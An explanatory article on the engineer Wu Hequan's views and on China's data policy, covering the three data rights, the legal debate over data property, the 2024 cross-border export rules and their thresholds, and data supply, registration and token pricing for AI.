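# Wu Hequan on data governance, data as a factor of production and cross-border data flows

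## Wu Hequan and China's rules on data ownership and trading, to 2023

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who speaks publicly on data governance, the rules, institutions and technical measures that decide who may collect, use, share and export data, and that keep it accurate and safe. He spent his career developing digital and optical communication systems. He was elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999, according to a page of inscriptions in the journal 科技导报 (Wu and Han, 2020). He has been vice president of the Academy and chairman of the Internet Society of China. By 2024 he directed the expert committee on national standardization and another that promotes IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, according to a university's announcement of one of his lectures (HKUST(GZ), *Data Development and Governance in the Era of AI*, 2024). This record gives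 his views weight with officials and universities, though his posts are in engineering and standards, not law.

In August 2013 Wu lectured to the Communist Party committee of Zhengzhou on the opportunities and challenges of big data. *院士解读大数据时代* (Cheng, Yuan and Zhang, 2013), a local newspaper's report of the talk, mostly describes uses of big data and does not mention data ownership or trading. Its examples include sensors that could save around 30 percent of the energy used by central air conditioning, and a phone that could detect an old person's fall and text a hospital.

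*大数据时代的机遇与挑战* ("Opportunities and challenges of the big-data era"), a fuller statement from the same year, is probably also by Wu. Its title is almost the same as that of the Zhengzhou lecture, but the copy on a Chinese university's website names no author. The author complained that some departments and organisations have large stores of data and refuse to share them, which leaves information incomplete and leads to duplicate investment. The author wanted the government to break up this hoarding and publish more data, and pointed to the United States federal government's single data portal. The legal proposals were that China should quickly pass an information-disclosure law, encourage data mining that serves groups while protecting the privacy of individuals, and define who may mine and use data and within what limits.

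Permission to use data is different from ownership, and the essay does not specify an owner. No text or reported speech from before 2024 has been found in which Wu takes a position on who should own data or how companies should trade it.

### Data as a factor of production

A factor of production is an input used to make goods and services. Chinese policy adds technology and data to the traditional list of land, labour and capital, and the phrase "data as a factor of production" (数据要素) now heads most official documents on the subject.

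Data differ from land and capital in that many users can have the same data at once. A farmer, an insurer and an airline can each hold a full copy of the same weather records, whereas a field grows one crop at a time and a firm can spend the same money only once. Because copying costs almost nothing, the seller keeps the data it sells and the buyer can pass them on. The value of data is also hard to determine. Liu and Wang Shouyang (2022), in *数据要素市场化配置的困境与对策探究*, point out that data produce value only together with other inputs, and that the same data can be worth quite different amounts in different businesses. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *面向数据权利、数据定价和隐私计算的数据驱动学习*, conclude that data are therefore harder to write contracts for, and harder to trade, than the older factors of production.

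Data can be shared widely, which makes them awkward to sell but attractive to planners. In *数据确权的误区*, the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua (2023) cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that sharing data creates 10 to 20 times as much value for users as for the holder, and 20 to 50 times as much for the economy as a whole. These ranges are too wide to rely on heavily, but they help explain why China has pushed for data to circulate.

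The policy took shape over about seven years. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015) in August 2015, and a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for a national big-data strategy, as Huanqiu's *用好大数据须有大智慧* recounts. Three statutes followed:

- The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, forbids breaking into networks and stealing data from them.
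- The Data Security Law of 2021 requires anyone who collects data to do so by lawful and proper means. It also commits the state to protecting the data-related "rights and interests" of people and organisations, without defining them.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, makes informed consent the usual basis for handling information about individuals.

These laws also govern the sending of data abroad. None of them settles who owns data.

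In a joint policy dated 30 March 2020, the Central Committee and the State Council called for a market in data as a factor of production. At the end of 2021, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology judged in *大数据白皮书* (2021) that the legal framework for data was in place, but that the basic institutions and market rules for circulating data were still being explored.

### The three data rights

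In December 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Constructing a Basic System for Data*, usually called the Twenty Data Measures (数据二十条) after its twenty points. The *Opinions* separates three rights that different parties can hold at the same time, instead of naming one owner for each piece of data.

The right to hold data resources protects a firm's control over data it has lawfully gathered or received. The right to process and use data covers work such as cleaning, combining and analysing data, and a firm can acquire this right by contract from the holder. The right to market data products lets a firm sell or license the products of that work and keep the income.

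Suppose that a carmaker collects and holds speed and location records from the cars it has sold. It signs a contract with an analytics firm, which may then process and use the records for the purpose in the contract, such as calculating average speeds on each stretch of road. The analytics firm removes whatever identifies a driver and builds an hourly congestion forecast. A traffic-information company then takes a licence to market the forecast to delivery firms. The carmaker still has its records and can make a similar agreement with someone else. The analytics firm cannot resell the records unless its contract allows it, and the traffic-information company can sell the forecasts but has no claim on the underlying records. The carmaker would meet more official caution if it tried to sell the raw records outright, since the Measures call for prudence in trading raw data.

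Under the Measures, the driver is a data source with a right to obtain, copy and transfer the data he or she generates. Records of where someone drives are also personal information, so the carmaker must handle them only as the driver has authorised, and the Measures prohibit blanket authorisation and forced consent. A driver can have the records corrected and in some cases deleted. The forecast may survive a deletion if the analytics firm has truly anonymised its inputs, because anonymised data no longer count as personal information, but location traces are hard to anonymise well.

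The Measures suggest that trustees might represent individuals in supervising how firms use their information. At a panel co-hosted by the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2023), one speaker hoped for a future "data bank" that would put half of the value of data into personal accounts and half into the public treasury. That idea gives the driver no enforceable right to a share of the proceeds.

Chinese readers knew a similar formula from farmland policy, which separates collective ownership, the household's contract right and the right to manage the plot. Zhou warns against the comparison because the other farmland rights derive from ownership, while the data rights are parallel rights of use that don't derive from an ownership right.

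The Measures treat government departments' files separately, as public data. The drafters wanted to break down "data silos", a problem much like the one the 2013 essay had described, and encouraged departments to supply models and verification services while keeping the raw data in place. Use for public welfare can be free under certain conditions, though industry may have to pay. Before the Measures, 193 local governments were running open-data platforms by October 2021, but Zhou found that the old complaints of small volume, low value and mostly static files persisted.

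All this is policy, not statute, so a court could not simply apply the three rights as it would a property law. Local lawmakers had been wary of creating new rights on their own. A draft regulation in Shenzhen gave people, companies and public bodies a full "data right" to control particular data and profit from them. The version the city adopted in 2021 dropped the phrase and protected "property rights and interests" in data products and services.

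### Why data were hard to trade

China set up data exchanges long before it had settled the question of data rights. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015, and more than forty followed. Trading volumes were tiny, and some exchanges recorded no trades. Liu and Wang Shouyang report that by March 2022, 29 of the companies behind the exchanges were not operating normally.

Unclear data rights were part of the problem. At a roundtable recorded by Zhang Yi (2021) in *数字化转型提速* for Wenhui Bao, a participant said that almost everyone in China uses the messaging service WeChat, yet it is hard to tell whether the data on it belong to Tencent, which runs it, or to the user. Ownership of hospital test results is similarly unclear. Platforms control the records that users generate, and some passed user data to outside developers without permission, earning income while users bore the privacy risk.

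Data are also hard to price. They are useful only in combination with software, staff and other data, so there is no agreed way to measure how much they contribute to a firm's profit. They may also lose value with age, or be worth most to whoever uses them first. The Guiyang exchange tried negotiated, fixed and real-time prices, taking account of features such as a dataset's completeness and time span. These features describe a dataset fairly well but are a much weaker guide to what a particular buyer could do with it.

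Buyers and sellers also had little reason to trust each other. Du Le, the head of a data company in Wuhan, told the Wenhui Bao panel that buyers could not be sure the data they bought were lawful, and that checking quality was often very expensive because it becomes clear only when the data are used. A seller who lets a customer inspect all the data before paying has already given them away, and after a sale the seller cannot easily stop further copying. *Navigating the Data Trading Crossroads*, a survey of research on data markets (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), also lists misuse among the main obstacles, along with privacy breaches and data monopolies. Some exchanges responded with systems that let buyers compute on data without seeing them.

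Supervision was the remaining difficulty. Du used a Chinese idiom, "nine dragons managing the water", to describe the many agencies with overlapping powers. He hoped that the National Data Administration, which the government decided in March 2023 to create, would end this overlap. The Measures had already asked for common standards, compliance checks and fewer trading venues.

Zhou thinks clear rights would not have brought enough trade to the exchanges, because an exchange collects data that have been cut off from the business in which they were useful, and legal title doesn't fix that. Microsoft closed two data marketplaces in 2017 after disappointing results, but the United States had not tried to solve the problem with a new property right either, so the closures could be due to unclear rights or to the separation of data from their business use. Du's experience is more informative.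 He said about 95 percent of his company's customers wanted a data service rather than the data themselves. That is one company's figure, but it fits the view that the exchanges were offering something few firms wanted to buy.

### The dispute over legislated data rights

The failed exchanges reflect a disagreement among Chinese lawyers over whether the legislature should create property rights in data. Zhou, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that it should not, while Wang Liming (2023), of Renmin University, argues in *数据何以确权* that it should.

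Zhou starts from a distinction that the American scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew in 1972. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a thing, such as a house, must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may interfere with the thing first and pay compensation later, at a level set by an outside authority, as with pollution or a road accident. Property rules work when boundaries are clear and the parties can bargain. Chinese farmland met that test once officials had registered the boundaries of each plot. Zhou thinks data do not meet it, because many parties use and rework the same stream at once, and a self-driving car that can produce one to five terabytes an hour still needs other people's data to drive safely. Bargaining with all of these parties beforehand would cost too much, which leaves liability rules.

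Zhou then argues that Chinese law already protects data better than that, so a new property right would add nothing. Criminal law punishes data theft, privacy law requires consent, and courts use the law on unfair competition against firms that copy a rival's data. Between 2016 and mid-2021, courts in Zhejiang province decided ten civil cases of this type by judgment and found unfair competition in nine.

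These two steps are hard to reconcile. If criminal penalties and consent rules already protect data as strongly as a property rule would, then data can have that kind of protection after all. A narrower claim is still defensible, that the law can forbid theft and collection without consent before anyone has decided who owns the data.

Zhou also objects that most Chinese proposals would probably leave data unused, because they give users and companies separate rights over the same data. The American lawyer Michael Heller named this problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a resource goes unused because too many people can each block its use. Overlapping patents that block one another are a familiar example. The European Union considered a "data producer's right" in 2017 but dropped the idea after wide opposition, including from industry. Its later draft Data Act required data holders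 to give users access.

Wang Liming argues that companies will spend more on collecting and organising data if rights let them count on the return. Without that spending, most records of shopping trips and taxi rides would vanish. Wang Liming also argues that rights make trading cheaper, because a buyer who cannot tell what the seller is entitled to sell must investigate, write a very long contract or walk away. In response to the objection that rights create data silos, Wang Liming says that companies without legal protection rely on technical barriers, which shut out everybody.

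Existing law also has gaps. Unfair-competition law reaches only businesses that compete, and judges have had to stretch its general clauses to cover data. Copyright requires originality, which a plain collection of facts lacks. Privacy law protects the person the data describe but doesn't make the data an asset of the company that assembled them. Wang Liming therefore proposes legislating two layers of rights, using the restaurant-review platform Dianping as an example. Diners keep their rights over personal information, which take priority. Restaurants can look up, copy and correct the data they supplied. The platform, as data processor, gets the property right in the collection as a whole, including the power to use it, earn from it and stop others from interfering.

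This design answers much of the anticommons objection, because it does not give millions of diners a property veto over the collection. But in the traffic example, the carmaker, a mobile network and a map company may each hold records of the same journey, so a product that uses all three sets still requires three agreements. Zhou would reply that contracts can handle this without new property rights. Wang Liming would say that clear rights make those contracts easier to write. Neither article includes evidence measuring how much difference property rights would make.

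The Zhejiang judgments do not settle the argument either. There are only ten, and they show that a company can stop a rival from taking its data. Wang Liming is also concerned with willing partners, such as a bank that might lend against a dataset or an investor asked to accept one as a capital contribution. If the analytics firm in the traffic example went bankrupt, unfair-competition law would help against anyone who had copied its forecasts, but a lender would want to know what the firm had been entitled to pledge. Under the Measures, rights and obligations should pass on together in a bankruptcy, and officials should study ways of registering data rights. Zhou thinks the Measures settle the argument, because they play down ownership and stress use. Wang Liming sees them as an outline that the national legislature still has to turn into law.

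## Privacy and cross-border data flows in Wu's 2024 lecture

Wu's lecture at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) on 10 September 2024, "Data Development and Governance in the Era of AI", dealt more with how data can move safely between organisations and countries than with the lawyers' question of what a company can own. The only record found is the abstract the university published, which lists the topics Wu planned to cover but includes very little of what he argued about them.

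Wu wanted data to be comprehensible, visible, interoperable, trustworthy and secure. The abstract doesn't define these words, but their meanings are fairly settled. Data are comprehensible if someone other than the collector can tell what each field means, and visible if potential users can find out that they exist. Interoperable data work in other organisations' systems. Trustworthy data are accurate and have a known origin, and secure data are safe from theft and tampering. These aims can conflict. For example, a hospital that lists its datasets in a public catalogue makes them easier for both researchers and thieves to find.

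Privacy is not among the five, and the word does not appear in the abstract. Most of the measures Wu listed deal with security, which keeps data away from people who have no right to them. Privacy also limits what people with lawful access may do with the data. For example, it governs whether an insurer may use a customer's records to raise the premium.

His broadest claim was that cross-border data flows have become a new driving force for globalization. Others in China were making similar claims. A month later, Wenhui Bao (2024) said that these flows were gradually overtaking trade and investment as a source of world growth, and cited a McKinsey forecast that they would contribute 11 trillion dollars to global GDP by 2025. Wang Rongming, whom the paper interviewed, cited another McKinsey estimate, that every 10 percent increase in data flows raises GDP by 0.2 percent. Neither number shows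 that the data cause the growth. Someone in Shanghai who orders a book from abroad creates both a data flow and a sale, and it may make more sense to count the data as part of trade than as a separate source of growth. Wu's abstract has no figures, so he may have meant something more modest, for example that a manufacturer can't run factories in several countries without sending data between them.

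### The technical measures

The abstract lists four groups of technology and describes none of them. The explanations below are general background, not Wu's own account.

**Authentication of users and addresses.** User authentication checks that the person or program requesting data is the one it claims to be, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. Address authentication checks the machine. Every internet packet carries a source address, but the basic protocol does not verify it, so an attacker can forge it. A network can discard packets whose source address doesn't match where they came from. This filtering stops some impersonation and makes it harder for a sender to deny having sent something. It does not help if a thief has an employee's real password or an attacker has taken over a machine with a genuine address. It also reduces privacy, because an address that reliably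 identifies a machine makes its owner easier to track.

A network can sometimes identify the kind of data passing through it from labels the sender attaches or from traffic patterns. Path tracing records which networks the data cross. With both, a hospital could detect files labelled as patient records heading for a foreign server and block them. But encryption hides the contents, and a careless or dishonest sender can attach the wrong label. Tracing also covers only movement across the network, so it won't reveal that a recipient has copied the files onto a memory stick.

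Wu's long-standing promotion of IPv6, which has enough addresses to give every device its own, might explain why addresses and paths feature so much in his list. According to China Daily's *The shining stars of cyberspace forging a digital future*, other engineers used IPv6, together with blockchain and privacy protection, to keep data traceable in a channel between research institutes in Macao and the European Union. However, no source found shows Wu giving IPv6 as his reason, and many people who have never worked on internet addressing also want data to be traceable.

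A trusted data space is a shared technical system in which organisations use each other's data under agreed and enforced conditions. The head of the International Data Spaces Association, an industry body, described the main parts of such a system at a conference thirteen days before Wu's lecture (Guiyang Daily, 2024). Each member runs a "connector", software that links its data to the other members' systems, and a certification scheme checks the connectors. Suppose a hospital shares scans with a drug company on condition that the company deletes them after thirty days. The hospital's connector sends these terms with the scans, and the company's connector should then refuse any use the terms don't allow and delete the scans on time.

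All this depends on the company's connector working as promised, and no connector can stop an employee from photographing a screen. Tao Jingwen, a director of the telecommunications company Huawei, told the conference that trust was the biggest problem, because data change hands quickly and ownership is hard to establish. His colleague Gan Bin said that the industry had not yet agreed on the architecture and scope of a data space, so it is uncertain which design Wu had in mind. The underlying systems are also exposed to attack. Xue and colleagues (2025) warn in *数据基础设施抗测绘理论与技术发展研究* that adversaries could map China's data infrastructure from outside, and count 3.3 billion exposed assets on the Chinese internet by the end of March 2023.

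Privacy computing goes further by letting organisations calculate with data they never show each other. The abstract does not name it, but speakers in Guiyang mentioned it alongside data spaces. Suppose three hospitals have 120, 75 and 210 patients with a rare disease and want only the total. The first adds a secret random number, say 5,000, to its count and passes on 5,120. The second adds its 75 and passes on 5,195. The third adds 210 and returns 5,405, and the first subtracts 5,000 to get 405. No hospital has seen another's count, but if the first and third share the numbers they saw, they can subtract 5,120 from 5,195 and learn the second's. More elaborate methods make such collusion harder. Even then, the total can reveal information about a patient. If the hospitals repeat the sum after one patient has left, the difference shows whether that patient had the disease.

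**Copyright protection for data.** Wu listed this among technologies, so he may have meant tools such as watermarks. A seller can add a few harmless made-up records to a dataset, different ones for each buyer, and use them to trace a leaked copy to its buyer. The watermark cannot prevent copying, and a buyer who reworks the data heavily may destroy it. Copyright law adds little because it requires originality. These measures also don't protect the people described in the data, since the right belongs to whoever compiled the dataset.

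### The export rules of March 2024

Wu also planned to introduce "relevant regulatory frameworks", which the abstract does not identify. Less than six months before the lecture, on 22 March, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had issued the main Chinese rules on sending data abroad, the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). They apply the three Chinese data laws and adjust three existing legal routes for sending data abroad.

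A security assessment is the most demanding route. Under the regulator's 2022 assessment measures, the company must first assess for itself whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how much data it involves and how sensitive the data are, and whether the foreign recipient can keep them safe. It then applies through the provincial office to the national regulator, whose approval lasts three years. The second route is a standard contract, a government template that the company signs with the recipient and files with the authorities. The third is certification, in which a professional body checks how well the company protects personal information.

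Wang Rongming explained in Wenhui Bao that the regulator's guidance on data export covers people abroad looking up or downloading data stored in China, as well as files sent out of the country. Keeping its servers in China therefore does not exempt a company from the rules.

Anyone sending important data abroad needs a security assessment, however small the quantity. In official answers from 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*, the regulator defines important data as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A company need not apply for an assessment on that ground unless the authorities have notified it, or announced publicly, that its data are important.

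The definition still leaves a lot undecided. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Governance of Cross-Border Flow of Industry-Specific Data*, complain that China's rules tend to treat all industries alike, without clearly distinguishing their levels of risk. A 2026 list for the car industry from the Beijing Municipal Government partly addresses this by describing many kinds of car data individually. But one entry covers supply-chain data that "reach a certain scale" without giving a figure. A parts maker would know that its supplier records might be important data, but not how many it could send abroad.

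The provisions exempt several kinds of transfer from all three routes:

- Data from trade, transport, academic cooperation, manufacturing or marketing, if they include no personal information or important data.
- Personal information collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, if nobody adds Chinese personal information or important data to it.
- Personal information needed for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking, a payment or an online purchase from abroad.
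- Staff information needed to manage employees across borders under lawful employment rules and collective contracts.
- Personal information needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property.
- Non-sensitive personal information about fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year.
- Data sent from a free-trade zone that are not on the zone's "negative list" of data that still need one of the routes.

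Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications networks, cannot use the 100,000-person exemption. Unless another exemption applies, they need a security assessment to send any personal information abroad. Exempt companies still have duties under the data laws, such as telling people about the transfer, getting their separate consent and assessing the effect on their privacy.

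### How the thresholds work

A Chinese retailer that doesn't run critical infrastructure or operate in a free-trade zone might send its customers' purchase histories to a foreign firm for analysis. The histories contain no sensitive information or important data. The contract exemption doesn't apply, because no customer's order depends on the analysis. The count of people whose data the retailer sends starts on 1 January. Under Beijing's car-industry list, each person counts once, however many records the company sends.

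By March the retailer has sent the records of 80,000 customers, which is under 100,000, so it needs none of the three routes. By June the total is 400,000, and it needs a standard contract or certification, as does any total from 100,000 up to one million. By October the total is 1.2 million, and the retailer needs a security assessment. According to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), that assessment must also cover the data the retailer has already sent under a contract or certificate, and later transfers must follow its outcome.

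Suppose a clinic's only transfer of the year is 5,000 medical records, each about a different patient. The Personal Information Protection Law treats health information as sensitive. The clinic can use a standard contract or certification if it sends records about fewer than 10,000 people, but needs a security assessment for 10,000 or more. The 100,000-person exemption does not cover sensitive information, so even one patient's record needs a contract or certificate unless another exemption applies. If the retailer also ran pharmacies and sent the same 5,000 records after October, the transfer would have to comply with the outcome of the security assessment the retailer already needed.

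The 2022 measures were much stricter. A company that handled the personal information of more than a million people needed an assessment before sending any of it abroad, so a retailer with 1.2 million customers would have needed one even to send the data of 80,000 of them. A smaller company needed an assessment once it had sent abroad the data of 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of 10,000, since the start of the previous year.

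The easing weakens privacy protection. Because the count resets every January, a company could send the records of 90,000 different customers abroad each year and never need a contract, a certificate or an assessment. After five years, 450,000 people's records would be abroad. The consent rules would still apply, but nobody outside the company would routinely have checked the recipient.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

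Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still lists the three routes and the 100,000-person exemption as current law. Regulators have since mostly filled in details and added exemptions for particular industries.

The regulator and the market-supervision agency jointly issued separate measures for certification on 14 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review*, 2026). Certification should suit multinational groups best, because a certified group can send personal information between its own companies without signing a separate contract with each foreign subsidiary. The regulator has also continued to explain the exemptions. In October 2025 it answered questions about transfers that need no route, and in July 2026 it answered more about staff information (Mok, *Questions and Answers on Policies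 and Regulations*, 2026).

Guidance from early 2026 exempts some of carmakers' data transfers from the compliance routes, whatever their volume or sensitivity, provided they contain no important data. One example in DLA Piper's *China new guidance on data transfer and identification of important data* (2026) is information about a security flaw that the company has already reported to the industry ministry. The carmaker can therefore warn engineers abroad about the flaw without waiting for the regulator.

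Free-trade zones have gone furthest. By the time of the regulator's 2025 answers, zones in Tianjin, Beijing, Hainan, Shanghai, Zhejiang and elsewhere had filed negative lists covering 17 fields, including cars, medicines, retail and reinsurance. A zone can adopt another zone's list for the same field, which should limit the differences between them. Shanghai has since updated its list, and China Briefing expects this to spare some foreign companies a slow assessment or contract filing. In *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026), however, China Briefing cautions that the advantage varies with the industries each zone's list covers and the data that qualify.

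Companies still face penalties under the looser rules. In July 2026, China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported that the travel company Ctrip had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data, and took the fine as a sign of stricter enforcement. Hotel and flight bookings are among the exempt transfers, but a travel company cannot assume that the exemption covers everything it sends abroad.

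### Compliance costs and national security

The accumulation of national rules, industry guidance and local lists has drawn complaints. Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, argue that the rules do not form a coherent system, sometimes conflict with each other and fit badly with international ones, so companies spend a lot on compliance without getting the results they hoped for. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Innovation Path of "Point-to-Surface Interaction" in the Nested Structure*, agree that the national rules make transfers less efficient, but they value the regional exceptions as a place to experiment. Their example is the Greater Bay Area, which comprises Hong Kong, Macao and nearby mainland cities. Under an arrangement from December 2023, companies there can send personal information between the mainland and Hong Kong with a standard contract or certification,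 without a security assessment. One of the pilot districts they name is Nansha, where Wu gave his lecture.

Hu Xiao, who headed the regulator's data bureau, defended the system in a 2024 article translated in Geopolitechs' *our data export rules do not target any specific country or company*. He wrote that the rules treat Chinese and foreign companies equally and do not single out any country. They restrict only important data and personal information, so ordinary business data can leave China freely. Geopolitechs reads this as a criticism of American rules then being prepared, which named China and several other countries.

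Hu also reported that the regulator had completed 234 security assessments by 8 May 2024 and refused 26, or about 11 percent. That rate is low, but Hu counted partial approvals as approvals, and the figure leaves out companies that did not apply because of the cost or uncertainty. By March 2025 the total had reached 298. Of these, 44 involved important data, and the regulator refused seven of those. It let 325 of 509 items of important data go abroad and held back the rest, more than a third. Companies can therefore send important data abroad, but one that applies has a fair chance of having to leave some out.

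The same figures support the official claim that the March 2024 provisions reduced the burden. The regulator completed 234 assessments in roughly the first twenty months of the system and only 64 in the next ten or so. The most likely explanation is that fewer companies needed an assessment, although slower processing would produce the same drop.

Academics in China disagree about whether the balance is right. Xu and Zuo (2025), in *China's Approach to Cross-Border Data Flow Governance*, present the system as a distinctive way to combine security with development. They would like technology to play a larger part in it, which is close to the emphasis of Wu's abstract. Zhang and colleagues see a tendency to stretch security grounds too far, which they call 泛安全化, roughly "treating everything as a security matter".

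The Chinese government uses the same word, 泛安全化, about other countries. In November 2024, two months after Wu's lecture, it published the *Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative*, which urges governments to oppose 泛安全化 in data policy and not to restrict particular countries or companies without factual evidence. The initiative also encourages negative lists, mutual recognition of standards and help for developing countries, and would ban back doors in digital products. Its preamble describes a new type of globalization driven by data flows, which is almost the same claim as in Wu's abstract. The similarity shows that his view was close to official thinking, but it doesn't show whether either influenced the other.

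The initiative is a non-binding appeal, but it sets out a test for restrictions on data flows. A government may impose them for a legitimate public purpose if they do not discriminate arbitrarily and go no further than the purpose requires. Hu's defence addresses discrimination but not Zhang and colleagues' worry about excessive restrictions, because a rule can apply equally to every country and still keep more data at home than security requires.

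## Data for AI and the safety of AI, 2024 to 2026

The rest of Wu's September 2024 lecture dealt with AI. According to the abstract from HKUST(GZ), he planned to survey China's computing power, algorithms, data and networks, then discuss the difficulty of collecting and labelling data for industry models, which are large AI models built for a single field such as medicine or steelmaking. His other topics were the originality of data, the trustworthiness of AI and the energy efficiency of large models. For this part too, only the headings are available. "Originality" could mean the creative originality that copyright law requires, or that the data is first-hand rather than copied or generated by another model.

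Data and computing power cannot replace each other. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the model's outputs fit the data. A faster computer finishes this sooner but does not correct errors in the data.

### How data problems become model problems

Suppose a steelworks trains a model to find cracks in photographs of welds. Of 10,000 photographs, 200 show cracks, but the labeller mistakenly marks 50 of these as sound. Training pushes the model to agree with the labels, so it learns to pass welds that look like those 50. The steelworks may not notice, because if the same labeller marked the test photographs, the test will count some of the model's mistakes as correct answers. Industry models are especially exposed to this because far fewer people can recognise a hairline crack than a cat.

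A model trained on books copied without a licence may reproduce passages from them, and the publisher may sue. Deleting the files leaves what the model learned from them in its parameters, so the surest remedy is to retrain it without the books. Scraping, the automated copying of websites, can also take a competitor's work. In *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展*, Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao (2026) of Nankai University describe a case from Shenzhen in which an AI investment platform got past a financial site's defences, scraped its investment strategies in bulk and charged customers for a service that cloned the trades.

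A model can also memorise a patient's record and repeat it to a stranger. Deleting the record at the hospital does not change the trained model, so Chen and Wang think the right to be forgotten has become much harder to apply. They add that AI can combine scattered clues to identify people in data with the names removed. Data can also leak before training. Attackers breached Mercor, a company that labels data for leading AI developers, through its software suppliers, and 4 terabytes of training material and user information went up for auction on the dark web.

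False data is easy to slip in when nobody knows where data came from. Chen and Wang cite an investigation by the state broadcaster CCTV in which a marketing firm invented a smart bracelet and posted more than ten fake articles about it. Within two hours, several leading models were recommending the bracelet. Cleaner training data would not have helped, because the models found the articles on the web while answering. Preventing this would have required a way to judge the source of a page.

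### Supply of datasets

In Fuzhou in April 2025, Wu said that China must strengthen the supply, circulation and use of data to release its value, and that AI has a significant role in managing data. *Nation pledges to further bolster digital endeavors* (Fan and Hu, 2025) reports his remarks in one sentence. Officials use much the same three terms, which makes the terms useful for organizing what the state has done since, but the overlap is not evidence that Wu influenced it.

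By August 2026 China had more than 126,000 high-quality datasets, the Chinese policy term for collections of data cleaned, labelled and checked so that they can train or test AI models. They totalled over 1,815 petabytes, an average of about 14 terabytes each, according to He Xinghui (2026) in *“数据创造价值”正从宏观叙事走向务实落地*. The telecoms company China Mobile has built 1,501 of them, covering 105 fields. In Guizhou, a state-backed data company has opened a "factory" where robots practise tasks in mock homes, shops and laboratories and record data for training other robots.

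These totals are a poor measure of quality, since a model may learn almost nothing from 14 terabytes of nearly identical video. The National Data Administration proposed a better test in the April draft of its *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), whose final version followed on 8 June. Evaluators would inspect the data and then check whether models work better with them. The whole country would accept the result of one evaluation, which would save money but also spread a careless evaluator's mistake.

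The draft also fits Wu's remark that AI can help manage data. It encourages three ways of labelling: a model labels and a person corrects, a person labels and a model checks, or models do both. The all-model method should be the cheapest, but models trained on similar photographs could miss the same cracks. The draft therefore calls for certified experts to do the specialised labelling.

On copyright, the draft would "appropriately expand" fair use, which is copying that needs no permission, and regulate the training stage flexibly. This would make more text lawful to train on but would not improve the text's quality. The draft is stricter about personal data. It forbids the illegal collection or use of sensitive data and calls for datasets to be traceable throughout their life cycle.

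### Circulation and the registration of data rights

By early July 2026 the National Data Administration had issued trial guidelines for registering data property rights, as Qiu Haifeng (2026) reported in *数据要素市场化价值化进程提速*. The first certificates had been issued by 21 September. In its headline, *我国首批数据产权“身份证”发放*, Southcn (2026) called them "identity cards" and said they would support treating data as company assets.

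Registration should make it easier to borrow against data. The analytics firm that built a congestion forecast from a carmaker's records could show a bank a certificate of its right to market the forecast. The bank would still have to value the forecast, and it might also want to see the underlying contracts, because an agency's trial guidelines do not have the force of a statute.

A register could also help AI developers by recording who supplied a dataset and on what terms. How much it helps depends on what the registrar checks, because one who sees only contracts and a description may not notice that the applicant scraped part of the data.

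Trusted data spaces are another way to circulate data, and He reports progress with them in more than 20 industries. The National Data Administration's spokesperson, Luan Jie, also wants data intermediaries to try barter, in which a company exchanges data for other data, orders, services, models or a chance to apply its data. Barter avoids the difficulty of setting a price, but each side must have something the other wants.

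### Use of data and the token as a price

Wu returned to the subject of use at the China Computing Power Conference on 12 September 2026, this time measuring it in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, often words or parts of words. He said that AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, had driven up token consumption. *中国工程院院士邬贺铨：2030年中国算力有望占到全球30%* (每经网, 2026) reports his figure for March as an average of 140 trillion tokens a day, which is about 100,000 for every person in China. *以词元为引擎推动智能经济高质量发展* (Tang Jie, 2026), an article in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, gives the same total and puts the figure for early 2024 at 100 billion.

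Wu did not treat the volume as an achievement and said that efficiency was what deserved pride. He also said that computing power rises in proportion to tokens, which is roughly right for a single model, but larger models do more calculation for each token. China had 21 percent of the world's computing power and the United States 46 percent, and he thought the national plan could bring China to 30 percent by 2030. If the rest of the world tripled its capacity by then, China would have to increase its own almost fivefold to reach that share.

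Some officials hope that tokens can also be used to price data. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in August 2026 that tokens offer a new way to solve the old problems of measuring the value of data and dividing the income. His agency's draft plan proposes trading in tokens and a token-based system for valuing datasets. Tang compares the token to the barrel of oil and the kilowatt-hour, and regards it as a new form of data as a factor of production.

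Chen Yuqi (2026) reports in *2026绿色算力（人工智能）大会* that a trading platform in Hohhot already charges users for exactly the tokens they consume. Those users are paying to run a model. But to pay the people who supplied its data, somebody has to decide what share of the income came from the data.

Suppose a hospital supplies labelled scans to a model developer in return for 5 percent of sales. The developer sells 2 billion tokens at 10 yuan per million, takes in 20,000 yuan and pays the hospital 1,000. The token count determines the size of the bill, but the hospital and the developer negotiated the 5 percent share, as they would have without tokens. If better scans then let the model produce the same diagnoses with half as many tokens, the hospital's income falls to 500 yuan at the same price per token.

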